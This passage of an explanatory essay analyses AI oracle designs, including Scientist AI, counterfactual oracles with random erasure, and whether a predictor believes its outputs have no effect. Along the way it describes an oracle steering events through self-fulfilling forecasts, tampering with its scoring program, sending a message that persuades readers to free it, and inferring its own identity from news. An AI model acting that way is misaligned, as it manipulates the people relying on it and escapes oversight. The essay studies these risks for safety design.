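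Bengio and colleagues require the training process to treat a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike, so that no update favours heads merely because it is heads. They do not require every Predictor that appears during training to pass, because a network with random starting values will make lopsided errors and may well give heads a probability of 0.6.

One example shows how the condition can prevent a system from steering through self-fulfilling forecasts. A marker moves along a line of whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. The system publishes a forecast of the chance that the next step will be to the right, and if the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the actual chance equals it. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct once published, so accuracy gives the system no reason to prefer one to another.

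To use this freedom to bring the marker to position 5, a system would have to forecast a step to the right with a probability above one half, perhaps 3/4, both when the marker is at 3 and when it is at −3. But reflecting the whole set-up around zero is one of the permitted rearrangements, and it turns "a step right from 3" into "a step left from −3". A consequence-invariant Predictor that forecasts 3/4 for a step right from 3 must therefore forecast 3/4 for a step left from −3, so it can't steer the marker towards 5 from both positions.

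The authors acknowledge that it could still pull the marker towards zero, which looks the same after the reflection. How much the condition protects against depends on which symmetries are available. In the bank example, no rearrangement can swap "run" and "no run", because the two are not equally likely. The condition therefore does less to rule out a forecast that favours one of them. The authors also call the condition hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they haven't established exactly how it relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences. They argue that a training objective which rewards particular outcomes would violate the symmetry condition, but they label this a claim rather than a theorem.

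Even with perfect compliance, training might accidentally produce a Predictor that steers events, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that such Predictors are rare, and that training without a signal for consequences does not directly favor them. This argument depends on quantities that they can't yet calculate.

### Where to place the supposition

Fornasiere and colleagues train with the question "if you were to output q", which can refer either to the program computing q or to the world receiving q. The distinction hardly matters in conversation, but it affects whether the supposition is coherent.

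A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. If such a program returns 0.42 when the newspaper asks about the bank, the code and the input fix that result, just as the numbers in a sum fix the total. Supposing that the same program returns 0.66 for the same input is like supposing that 6 is a prime number, because no possible situation fits the description. If the programmers had written different code, they would have written a different program.

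Williamson defends the orthodox view that everything follows from an impossible supposition, so a run and no run would both follow from this one. He discusses an apparent counterexample. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had found a way to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which mathematicians have since proved impossible. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, would sick children in the mountains of South America have cared? Most people would say no, but the orthodox view makes it true both that they would have cared and that they wouldn't.

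Some philosophers reject this result. They consider impossible worlds as well as possible ones and ask what happens in the relevant impossible worlds, which lets them keep the ordinary answer about the children. A designer who did the same would need a rule for deciding which impossible worlds are relevant. If the program returns 0.66 here, for example, the rule would have to determine whether it also returns 0.66 when the Scaffold runs it for a safety check, and whether and how much the arithmetic inside it changes. A training target needs one correct number for each question, and these choices could change that number.

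One defense of the supposition about the program is that a physical computer can malfunction. The machine in the newspaper's office could display 0.66 even though its program yields 0.42, but that changes the question to one about a faulty computer. Another is that the 2026 Predictor may average over randomly chosen explanations. In that case another draw might have produced 0.43, but only a very strange one would have produced 0.66.

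A better defence comes from causal modelling. An intervention can replace the rule for any variable, even a rule that allows only one result. A modeller can replace the program's calculation with 0.66 and trace the effects. If the calculation affects the depositors only through what the system releases, the effects on them will be the same as under do(release = 0.66). This probably explains why "if you were to output q" seems easy to understand. We picture people reading the number, and we don't ask what would have to change in the arithmetic to produce it.

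But in that case the designer may as well place the intervention on the release. As part of its job, the Scaffold can publish a different number from the one Q computed, or withhold the number altogether. So "the system releases nothing" can be true without any change to the program, the input or the laws of arithmetic. The Predictor can return 0.42 and still work out what would follow if nobody received it. And because the release comes after the calculation, supposing that it doesn't happen gives the Predictor no reason to revise its view of the data it used.

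The 2025 proposal allows for a more drastic supposition, in which the system is absent from the imagined world. This supposition is as harmless as Williamson's sentence about a world without thinking. The system must exist to answer the question, but LawZero might never have built it.

Intervening on the release removes only the effects that pass through it. An engineer who sees 0.66 in an internal log might move her savings to another bank and tell her friends to do the same. In the model, do(nothing published) leaves these effects in place, since the number reached her without any release. Unless designers count logs as releases or lock them away, the chance of a run when the system releases nothing may still depend partly on the number it computed.

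## Which situation "no effect" describes

If a user tells the Predictor only to "assume that your outputs have no effect", the Predictor has to work out which situation the user means. If this assumption is read as part of a counterfactual question, the question is incomplete until the user also specifies why the outputs have no effect.

### Five ways to have no effect

The literature on oracles and on Scientist AI contains at least five candidates. In the case of the bank, they are:

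- Somebody erases this output before anyone reads it.
- The newspaper prints the output and everyone ignores it.
- Nobody ever reads any output of the system.
- Nobody ever built the system.
- No system like it exists anywhere.

The February 2025 proposal for Scientist AI allows several of these and lets the user choose. The choice makes a difference whenever people would respond to the missing forecast. An invented town shows how large the difference can be:

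- If depositors read the system's forecast and trust it, the chance of a run is 0.60.
- If the newspaper has no forecast, it prints a columnist's guess, which depositors half believe. The chance is then 0.30.
- If depositors ignore whatever the newspaper prints about the bank, the chance is 0.20.
- The banking supervisor has used the system's earlier answers to strengthen weak banks. Without that help, each of these figures would be 0.10 higher.
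- A rival company dropped its plans for a similar system when this one came out. Otherwise it would have sold one to the same newspaper and the same supervisor.
- The bank has lent money to firms that build data centres for such systems. Without those loans, the chance of a run would be 0.05 lower.

The newspaper asks how likely a run is, assuming that the system's outputs have no effect. Each situation gives a different answer:

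| Situation | What happens in the town | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| This output erased | The columnist's guess appears, and the supervisor has had the earlier answers | 0.30 |
| Printed but ignored | The forecast fills the space, and nobody reacts | 0.20 |
| No output ever read | The columnist's guess appears, and the supervisor has had no help | 0.40 |
| System never built | The rival's system supplies the newspaper and the supervisor | 0.60 |
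| No such system anywhere | The columnist's guess appears, the supervisor has had no help, and the bank has made no data-centre loans | 0.35 |

The chance is also 0.60 when the system exists and its forecast is printed. Supposing that nobody built the system therefore removes none of the forecast's effect, because the rival's forecast frightens depositors just as much. Only the "ignored" case removes the depositors' reaction and nothing else. That case is also the hardest to imagine as an ordinary event, since people who trust the newspaper would need some reason to disregard the forecast.

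LawZero's release variable only partly settles which situation "no effect" describes, because withholding a release removes the answer to only one question. If the newspaper asks both "Will there be a run this month?" and "Will the bank stay open all month?" and withholds only the first answer, readers can work out much the same thing from the second. The no-release baseline is therefore closest to the case where somebody erases this output. To remove more of the system's influence, the question has to specify that more answers are withheld. Other systems' forecasts are still not covered, since Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave several interacting ones to future work.

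### When the system supposes itself away

The "never built" case causes trouble even without a rival company ready to step in. Rubi and Johannes describe a recursion in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post on what oracles might learn to predict. When somebody asks an oracle an important question, the oracle has strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer. If it supposes that it does not exist, it should predict that those people will build another oracle and ask that one. The second oracle also supposes that it does not exist, so it predicts a third, and so on. The answers pass back along the chain until they reach a fixed point, a forecast that comes true when published, and the first oracle returns that forecast.

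Suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 if no forecast appears and 0.1 + 0.8p if the newspaper prints a forecast of p. An oracle that leaves out every forecast outputs 0.1. An oracle that predicts one replacement, which in turn predicts none, outputs 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Two replacements in the chain give 0.244, and three give about 0.295. As the chain grows, the output approaches 0.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast, even though the assumption was meant to exclude the effect of forecasts.

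One repair is to suppose a world in which nobody can build an oracle. This stops the chain, but Rubi and Johannes point out that such a world may be too unlike ours to be informative. It might still produce useful research on making AI safe, but it would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, because trading programs and excited investors can make self-fulfilling forecasts too. Another repair is to replace the oracle with a simpler one that publishes a fixed set of probabilities. In the example, a replacement that always publishes 0.1 leads to an answer of 0.18, while one that always publishes 0.5 leads to 0.5. Somebody has to choose the replacement, and letting the original oracle do so would be risky.

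A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggested supposing that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their outputs, which the commenter considered closer to our world than having no oracles. A second oracle would then be as useless as the first, so nobody would have a reason to build it. Another commenter replied that people who got no answer from the first oracle would build one that worked, but then granted that this objection applies to "this oracle gives no answer" and not to "no oracle gives an answer". The second commenter thought the wider assumption would need something like a logical counterfactual, a supposition that contradicts logic or mathematics. The first proposed treating the wider assumption as a law of nature instead.

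The law-of-nature version stops the recursion without requiring a contradiction, but its weakness is that it changes so much of the past. If nobody could ever have read an oracle's output, the supervisor in the invented town would have had no help with weak banks, and few people would have paid to build oracles. Intervening on the releases of all such systems only from today onwards could avoid most of this. In the town, that gives 0.30 instead of 0.40. But the world model must then contain a release variable for every system that matters, including other companies' systems.

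### An unread answer as evidence

A question that specifies "nobody reads this output" can still get a bad answer if the system treats the output going unread as evidence about what else has happened. Suppose emergencies, such as a cyberattack on the newspaper, happen on 1 day in 100. The system's output goes unread 9 times in 10 during an emergency, because people have other things to do, but only 1 time in 100 on an ordinary day.

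Over 10,000 days there will be about 100 emergencies, with 90 unread outputs, and 9,900 ordinary days, with 99 unread outputs. Emergencies therefore account for 90 of the 189 unread outputs:

P(emergency | unread) = 90/189 ≈ 0.48.

Learning that an output went unread raises the probability of an emergency from 1% to about 48%. If somebody instead locks the output away on a day chosen without regard to events, the silence carries no such information:

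P(emergency | do(unread)) = 0.01.

This changes the forecast for the bank. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.5 in an emergency and 0.1 otherwise. Intervention gives 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.10, while conditioning gives about 0.29. A newspaper that used conditioning to find the risk without its own influence would get almost three times the right figure, and couldn't detect the mistake from the figure alone.

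Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry about an extreme case of this. They consider how to safely use a large language model to predict what else would be observed, given some observations. Such a model also infers what caused the observations. Given that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, it infers that the treasure was already there yesterday. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so a model that conditions on being ignored may infer that something very odd has happened. In the worst case, it infers that a deceptive AI has already taken over. Its predictions would then describe that world, and might include whatever the deceptive AI would write.

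The trouble comes from the evidence, not from whether the model believes the assumption. Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that predicting a counterfactual world should work whether or not the model thinks it is in that world. They contrast this with asking a model to predict the past, so that its answer comes too late to affect the outcome. That approach does require the model to have a true belief about itself, because a model that wrongly placed itself in the past could think its predictions still had an influence.

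They propose fixing this with a random number generator, ideally a quantum one. People commit in advance to ignore the predictor's output if the generator produces a certain number, and the predictor is asked for a probability given that number. In the example, suppose the number comes up one time in ten, whatever kind of day it is. Conditioning on it leaves the probability of an emergency at 1%. The question has to mention the number, not just that the output went unread. Conditioning only on the output going unread gives about 8%, because some outputs still go unread due to emergencies.

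The repair also relies on the order being genuine. A language model receives a report that the generator produced the number, and somebody could have forged it. If intruders forged an order in half of the emergencies without a real order, seeing an order would raise the probability of an emergency to about 5%. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the method to leave some extra suspicion of a hidden deceptive agent. They add that people in the predicted world may take a very unlikely draw as evidence that they live in a simulation, and so behave differently.

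Modeling the silence as an intervention requires no generator, because the silence is never used as evidence. But the system has to understand interventions, so the 2026 design for Scientist AI would train the Predictor on questions that contain do(...). A language model that receives only ordinary text may treat an intervention described in words as an observation.

### The counterfactual oracle

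Randomness can also go into the training itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if it expected nobody to read the answer. It works as follows:

1. Somebody asks about a quantity that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle returns a number.
3. A random event, which has a small probability, decides whether to erase the number.
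4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer against it and gives the oracle that score as its reward.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error, so that the oracle maximises its expected score by reporting its true expectation. Because the reward is zero on every other occasion, it works like the one that made an agent act as if a coin always landed tails, with "somebody reads the answer" in place of heads. The oracle cannot change the probability of an erasure, so its best strategy is to maximise its expected score on the occasions when its answer is erased. Nobody reads the answer on those occasions, so it cannot affect the outcome, and there is one best number to give.

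In the earlier bank example, both 0.18 and 0.66 came true once published. A counterfactual oracle does best to answer 0.18, because it is scored only on the occasions when its answer is erased. The chance of a run on those occasions is 0.18, so an answer of 0.18 has an expected squared error of about 0.15, compared with 0.38 for an answer of 0.66.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible message would get its readers to set it free. Sending such a message would bring the oracle no reward, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its message.

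Random erasure also removes the problem of the unread output. The draw is independent of emergencies and the bank's finances, so conditioning on an erasure gives the same probability as intervening to cause it. In every scored case, nobody read the answer, so the assumption is true. Training therefore never rewards the oracle for asserting something false or requires it to predict what would happen in an impossible situation.

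Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that the design can work without rewards. A plain predictor receives a series of past observations, with a special message wherever an erasure occurred. To get a counterfactual prediction, the user adds the erasure message to the end of the series and asks for the next observation. This puts the assumption into the input, as the question reading requires, and the user can leave it out. Armstrong suggests comparing the predictions made with and without the message to estimate how far a prediction could manipulate events. However, the two are not equivalent, because the predictor with the message predicts what would have happened if nobody had seen its output, while the one without it outputs a number that confirms itself, and there may be several such numbers.

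*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this structure as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the first.

### What an erasure leaves in place

The counterfactual oracle predicts what happens in the first of the five situations, in which somebody erases this output. It is trained on real erasures, so its predictions reflect whatever people do when a forecast goes missing. In the invented town, that would include the effect of the columnist's guess, so the oracle would learn to predict 0.30.

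Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude from this that the quality of the answers people read depends on what they do when an answer is erased. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle whether a new treatment will work. The answer is informative only if the hospital still tests the treatment when the answer is erased. If doctors wait for the oracle's approval before they test anything, an erased answer means no test, and the oracle has nothing to learn from.

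Rubi and Johannes also warn against asking a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle's score would then come from a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. If the newspaper did this with the bank question, the first oracle's best answer would be close to 0.18 or 0.66, depending on which the second oracle gave. They expect users to make this mistake, because people who want an answer will ask again, perhaps in other words. Even answers to related questions can carry information about the hidden answer.

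Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If the oracle's prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the companies earned fixed profits from 25 down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the number the oracle predicted. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased predictions. Its error fell to zero on those predictions, but not on the ones people read.

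For example, suppose a company would earn 6 on its own and the oracle predicts 6. Investors respond to the prediction, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle had learned to predict what the company would earn on its own, and it did so correctly, but its prediction was 1.8 below the actual profit. The experiment uses made-up companies and a simple rule for how people react, so it shows that the gap can persist after perfect training, but not how large it would be in practice.

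### The same design as supervised learning

Wei Dai described the proposal in terms of ordinary machine learning in the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the right answer, or label. In Dai's description, an erasure means that the current question is a training example. The system's answer stays in protected storage until the label is available, and then a simple program measures the distance between the answer and the label. People may look at the question while they produce the label, but the system's answer must not influence them.

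This differs from training once on a fixed set of examples in two ways. The system keeps learning while in use, so it can adjust when the world changes, and the training examples are picked at random after the system has answered. Wei Dai takes the second point from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if the system can't predict which examples will be picked, there can be no noticeable difference between the questions it trains on and the questions it answers for users. A system that behaves well on the training questions must then behave well on users' questions too.

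Historical data alone would not settle how an oracle handles its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues note that a new model's predictions have never affected its training data, so the data give no reason to take that influence into account. The data also give no reason to ignore it, because they contain no case in which a prediction would normally have had an effect but did not. Random erasure supplies such cases. A forecast about the bank would usually reach depositors, and when it is erased, the system learns what happens if they don't see it.

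### Objections to random erasure

When there are several oracles, erasing one's forecast may leave the others' in place. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other's. The only stable pair of answers is then a fixed point, which the design was meant to avoid.

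The earlier rule for the bank shows the size of the problem. The chance of a run is 0.1 with no forecast and 0.1 + 0.8p with a forecast of p in print. Suppose two oracles answer the question, each loses 1 answer in 100 to its own random draw, and either forecast has the full effect if it appears alone. When the first oracle's answer disappears, the second's is still in print 99 times out of 100. If both give the same answer p, it must satisfy

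p = 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.8p,

which gives about 0.48. Each oracle assumes, correctly, that nobody read its own answer, and between them they come close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.5.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post attributed the problem to the separate random draws. If both companies used the same draw in the same way, both answers would disappear together and each oracle would learn to answer 0.1. That works in the example, but it requires the competitors, and everyone else with a good forecasting system, to coordinate. Hubinger and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that another AI might predict what the first one would have answered, so even a hidden answer can have an effect. They conclude that a model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems in it, which is the last and most remote of the five situations.

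**Rare erasures.** The system learns only from answers that nobody can use. If 1 answer in 100 is erased and the system gets one question a day, it receives three or four training examples a year, and 500 examples would take about 137 years. Erasing answers more often speeds up learning but wastes more of them. One way around the first objection is to score the system only when two independent oracles both have their answers erased, but that would leave only 1 question in 10,000 for training.

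Designers could train the system on historical data first and use erasures only to correct it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) goes further by making the erasures happen only in the planning world, the model that the system uses to work out its answer. Users can then read every real answer, but the system depends on its model of what happens when nobody reads, and no real erasures check that model. The original design is slow because it waits until an answer goes unread, which is also why its scores can be trusted. LawZero makes the same tradeoff as the 2021 design when it intervenes on the release variable, which lets it describe an unread forecast without waiting for one.

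Christiano's guarantee covers the questions, which are alike whether or not an erasure follows. It does not cover what happens afterwards, because people read the answer only when there is no erasure. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* extends this objection to counterfactual questions in general. Anyone who reads the answer is not in the situation it describes, and knew when asking that they would not be. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer is therefore about the wrong situation.

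The objection is correct that the answer leaves out the effect of people seeing the forecast, as in the case of the company that earned 7.8. But "6 if nobody sees this" is still true after somebody sees it. A user who wants the figure for a published forecast has to ask a different question, which the rewarded version of the counterfactual oracle can't answer because it is never scored on published forecasts. LawZero's 2026 Predictor is supposed to answer both questions.

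The design assumes that the oracle cannot influence the program that scores it. Alex Turner questioned this in the discussion under Wei Dai's post, because a physical machine computes the score and a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Another participant replied that the usual training method would not push the system towards tampering. Participants also discussed what kind of system would be safe even if it could tamper, and one suggestion was a system that minimises its error while "pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label". Wei Dai added a note to the post reporting a change of mind about whether supervised training rules out such manipulation. Random erasure ensures that nobody reads the answer whenever it is scored, but it can't ensure that the oracle has no influence on its score, so a system that could tamper would have to be safe for some other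 reason.

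## The assumption as something the system believes

Under both the question reading and the counterfactual oracle, the system can know that people usually read its answers. Critics of Scientist AI describe a system that lacks this knowledge. On their account, the assumption "my outputs have no effect" is part of the system's model of the world, or follows from a gap in that model.

### The charge of blindness

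One critic posted a list of about twenty objections to the 2025 paper on a forum. The list first describes a system that answers as if its words changed nothing, or as if it did not exist, but later describes one "blind to its own existence or effects". The critic's first complaint is about accuracy. Another, about safety, is that a blind system could still pass information to itself. Its answers change the world, people collect new data, and the system analyses that data in the next round without knowing that its earlier answers affected it.

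The critic later compares this blindness to the anvil problem, a thought experiment in which a machine lets an anvil fall on its own processor because its model of the world doesn't connect that processor with its own thinking. The critic expects the wrong answers to extend well beyond such narrow cases.

One critic fears that the system will be blind, while the commenter who expected a powerful system to form hypotheses about itself doubts that it will stay blind. This commenter grants only that the system might have "indexical uncertainty", which means knowing what the world contains without knowing which part of it one is. Together, the two objections create a dilemma for anyone who relies on blindness, because a blind system is wrong about its own situation and a system that stops being blind loses whatever protection the blindness gave.

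The wording of the 2025 paper partly encourages this reading. Bengio and colleagues first say only that the system lacks "built-in" situational awareness, but a few pages later they write that it has "no situational awareness". Sympathetic readers have taken the stronger phrase literally. In *Addressing the existential risks of AI*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains "non-agentic" by writing that the system "does not know it can affect the real world". But on the 2025 paper's account of agency, a system could know all about its influence and still be non-agentic because it has no goals.

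### A reconstruction of the argument

Neither critic sets out an argument that the system believes something false. The strongest version that their remarks support would run like this:

1. The system answers every question as if its outputs had no effect on the world.
2. An assumption that governs every answer, and that the system never drops, works as a belief.
3. Once people use the system, the assumption is false.
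4. Therefore, the system has a false belief about itself.

The second step is more plausible than it may look. If a man plans every shopping trip on the basis that the shops close on Mondays, and advises his neighbours accordingly, it would be odd to say that he only supposes they do. If belief is a pattern of dispositions, he has the whole pattern, and so he believes that the shops close on Mondays.

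LawZero's designs don't always answer as if their outputs had no effect, since the no-effect question was optional in 2025 and the 2026 Predictor must also forecast the effects of releases. But somebody could build a system that does. Suppose the newspaper's software adds "assume that nobody reads this answer" to every question before passing it to the Predictor. The journalists would then only get answers made under that assumption. But the assumption is in the newspaper's software, and whether the Predictor believes it depends on how the Predictor would answer without the added text.

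A system may never drop an assumption and still not believe it, just as a glass that is always kept in a padded box never breaks but is still fragile. The Predictor behind the newspaper's software may be disposed to answer 0.42 to the plain question about the bank, even though nobody ever asks it. Its recorded answers then look like a believer's, but its dispositions are different.

But a neural network has to acquire this disposition through training. Suppose every training question contained the no-effect clause. One network might return 0.18 when the clause is present and 0.42 when it is absent. Another might ignore the clause and return 0.18 in both cases. The two networks give the same answers to every training question, so they have the same loss, and the training data give no reason to prefer the first. If training produces the second network, the critics are right about it, because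 it has no disposition to answer differently when the clause is absent, and little remains to distinguish its supposition from a belief.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the distinction between what people claim and what is true. Most of their training data record that somebody claimed something, so a Predictor might get little practice at judging whether the claims are true. They propose that, during training, whenever the system has to explain why somebody made a claim, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. They also suggest testing the system with minimal pairs, which are questions that differ in only one respect. Both ideas could be used for self-exclusion. Developers could train the Predictor on questions with and without the no-effect clause, then ask about the same bank both ways. If the Predictor gave the same answer to both, in a case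 where the forecast would clearly affect the outcome, that would be evidence for the critics' view.

Even then, an assumption that governs every answer may not govern everything the system has learned. A system could return 0.18 every time because of its incentives while its model contained a higher number. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network's internal representations could contain beliefs that the Predictor never expresses as statements.

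The assumption that an output has no effect is sometimes true of a single answer. It is true if the Scaffold withholds the answer and nobody finds it in the logs, or if a counterfactual oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it. If operators erase one answer in a hundred and the others all have some influence, a system that believes this of each answer will be right one time in a hundred. As a general claim about all the system's outputs, the assumption is false if even one of them has an effect, such as a printed forecast that worries a depositor.

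If Scientist AI were used as planned, the general claim that its outputs have no effect would be plainly false. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes two main uses. In the near term, the Predictor's estimates of harm would help decide which actions of an untrusted AI agent go ahead. Later, designers would turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. The outputs would then trigger or block actions without anyone having to read them.

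The argument therefore holds against a system that was never trained to answer the plain question and whose answers people use, but not against a Predictor that can answer that question correctly, however often its users choose not to ask it.

### Certainty and missing variables

A system of the kind that the argument does reach could hold its false belief in either of two forms. It may have a variable for what it releases, and give probability zero to every theory in which a release changes anything. In the example with the weak or sound bank, it would calculate

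P(run | do(warning published)) = P(run | do(nothing published)) = 0.18,

although a warning really raises the chance of a run to 0.66. Alternatively, its model may have no release variable at all. The system then has the single number P(run) = 0.18, and "do(warning published)" has no meaning for it.

A question about the forecast's effect can show the difference. Suppose a journalist asks how likely a bank run is, given that depositors react to the forecast. A system that is certain they won't react would have to condition on an event with probability zero, so any number would be consistent with its beliefs. A designer who builds in self-exclusion as a certainty therefore restores the freedom to choose an answer, which self-exclusion was meant to remove.

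The certain system can avoid the problem by treating the question as a counterfactual, replacing its rule for how depositors behave and calculating 0.66 from the new rule. A system with a missing variable cannot do this because it has no such rule to replace.

### Coherent and false

It may seem that a system which affects the world and denies it must contradict itself somewhere. But probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Suppose that the editor tosses a coin to decide whether to print a warning, and that the system is certain the warning has no effect. It would assign these probabilities:

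| Bank | Newspaper | Run | No run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Warning | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weak | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sound | Warning | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Sound | Nothing | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The eight numbers are all non-negative and add up to 1. The probability of a run is (0.05 + 0.04) / 0.5 = 0.18 after a warning and the same after no warning. The table satisfies every axiom of probability, but it doesn't describe the town.

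Following the probability axioms protects the system from a guaranteed betting loss, but not from losing on average. Suppose it sells tickets that pay 1 if there is a run, and charges 0.18 for each, which it considers fair. No set of bets at its prices is certain to make it lose, but somebody who knows the depositors can buy a ticket after every warning. Those tickets pay out 66 times in 100, so the buyer gains 0.48 per ticket on average.

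Better training wouldn't fix an error that comes from the starting assumptions. If the prior gives no weight to theories in which forecasts have effects, the training target in the 2026 design contains the error too, and a Predictor that reproduced the target exactly would have zero loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that their target can be mistaken because of too little data, a bad prior or a misspecified model (one whose hypotheses don't include the truth). They define honesty as reporting this target without any strategy, so a Predictor with a false belief about its own influence could be honest in their sense.

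### "I am not here now"

"I am not here now" is a well-known example in the philosophy of language of a claim that contains no contradiction but seems to be false whenever somebody makes it. It relies on indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. On David Kaplan's theory of indexicals, the opposite claim, "I am here now", seems to be true every time somebody says it. Yet it isn't a necessary truth, because, as Sidelle (1991) points out in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, nobody has to be in any particular place.

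The sentence "Nobody will ever read this forecast" is similar. It could be true, since plenty of forecasts go unread, but it is false whenever someone reads it. A system that bases all its forecasts on this belief is wrong exactly when someone can use the forecast.

The likeness is weaker for "my outputs have no effect". The rules for "I", "here" and "now" make Kaplan's sentence false whatever the speaker's circumstances. The no-effect claim is false because depositors respond to the forecast, and it would be true if they read the forecast and did nothing differently.

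Recordings complicate both Kaplan's account and the comparison. On an answering machine, "I am not here now" makes sense and is usually true. Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, calls this the classic apparent counterexample to Kaplan and argues that recording devices introduce special contexts with their own conventions for indexicals. A forecast resembles a recording because a machine computes it at one time and people read it at another. Somebody who records the greeting at home is speaking falsely by the ordinary rules, and the message becomes true once they have gone out. "Nobody has read this forecast" undergoes the opposite change, since it is true while the number is still in the computer and false when the paper comes out. A system that believed it only about the moment of computation would be right, but the newspaper asked about the coming month, and by then people will have read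 the forecast.

The word "my" raises a separate issue, because a system could know a great deal about a certain machine without knowing that it is that machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers study indexicals, words such as "my", partly for insight into self-knowledge. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes an oracle that has no concept of "me" and finds a cure for cancer. Newspapers report on the oracle, which runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, and the oracle reads the stories and perhaps even its own source code. It adds the machine in Mexico to its model of the world and tries to predict what that machine will do, as it would with anything else. If asked how somebody might cure Alzheimer's disease, it may describe scientists in Mexico who consult their oracle.

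This system can predict that people will act on what the machine in Mexico tells them, and lacks only the thought that it is that machine. The post's author sees a small risk that the oracle might wrongly predict that the machine gives manipulative answers, and then repeat them. As a precaution, the author would ask for a cure found by people with no access to any AI oracle. This puts an assumption into the question, even though the proposal starts from a concept the system lacks.

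### What it takes to keep the belief

A system can keep a false belief about its influence if no evidence can move it, or if no evidence reaches it. The first requires a prior of exactly zero, and a very small prior won't do. Suppose the theory that printed forecasts frighten depositors takes 20 more bits to state than the theory that they don't. At one halving per bit, the odds against it begin at about a million to one. Suppose also that a forecast raises the chance of a run from 0.2 to 0.6, and that the system sees records of 40 banks with printed forecasts, 24 of which had runs. Each run multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 3, and each bank without a run halves them. Altogether, the evidence multiplies the odds by

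3²⁴ / 2¹⁶ ≈ 4.3 million,

so the theory ends up favoured by about four to one. Forty banks are enough to overturn a million to one.

Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of certainty, because they require the prior to give every causal model in their range a probability above zero. A preference for short theories also works against the false belief. The training data contain plenty of forecasts by other people, so the system can learn that printed forecasts move depositors. If it knows that the newspaper will print its answer, it would need an extra clause in its theory to believe that the answer has no effect, saying that printed forecasts move depositors except when they come from this system. That clause makes the theory longer and so less probable, and nothing in the data supports it.

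The remaining method is to keep the evidence from the system. Developers would have to remove news stories about the system, papers that describe its design, any records from which it could reconstruct its own role, and forum threads in which people discuss whether such systems know that they exist. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* doubted that this is feasible, having tried something similar at a former employer, which sold insights about advertising. The company removed personal details from customer data before exporting it to the European Union. The data met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about three people on average.

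The post's author would rather control the program than the data, by labeling some variables as describing the world and others as describing the system itself, then formally verifying that the two never mix. The author notes that this could fail if a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of operations, leaked information about the hardware into the world model. It also proved hard to define what a self-unaware program should lack. The post first gave any fixed calculation from inputs to outputs as an example of such a system, but the author withdrew it after a commenter objected that a traditional reinforcement learning agent could also be a deterministic program.

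A system might not even need a leak. The author describes how it could start from the premise that it is a predictive model and infer that it probably runs on some hardware. It could then look for news about AI projects and work out which one it belongs to. Having no memory between questions wouldn't prevent this, because every fresh copy starts with everything the system learned in training.

### When the system learns that its answers matter

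Suppose developers keep the system ignorant for a year, then retrain it on data that include the year's news. That news includes reports of the system's own printed forecasts and of what depositors did afterwards. This would be routine in the 2026 design, since later training runs may include the observed effects of earlier answers.

If the developers rewarded the system for accurate forecasts after deployment, only its ignorance of its own influence kept it from using that influence. Once it learns that a printed forecast can make itself come true, it can start to choose forecasts for that purpose, including one that ruins the bank. If the training was consequence-invariant, the same discovery improves the forecasts and gives the system no reason to steer anything. A false belief therefore protects against steering only when the training has gone wrong, and only until the system discovers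 its influence.

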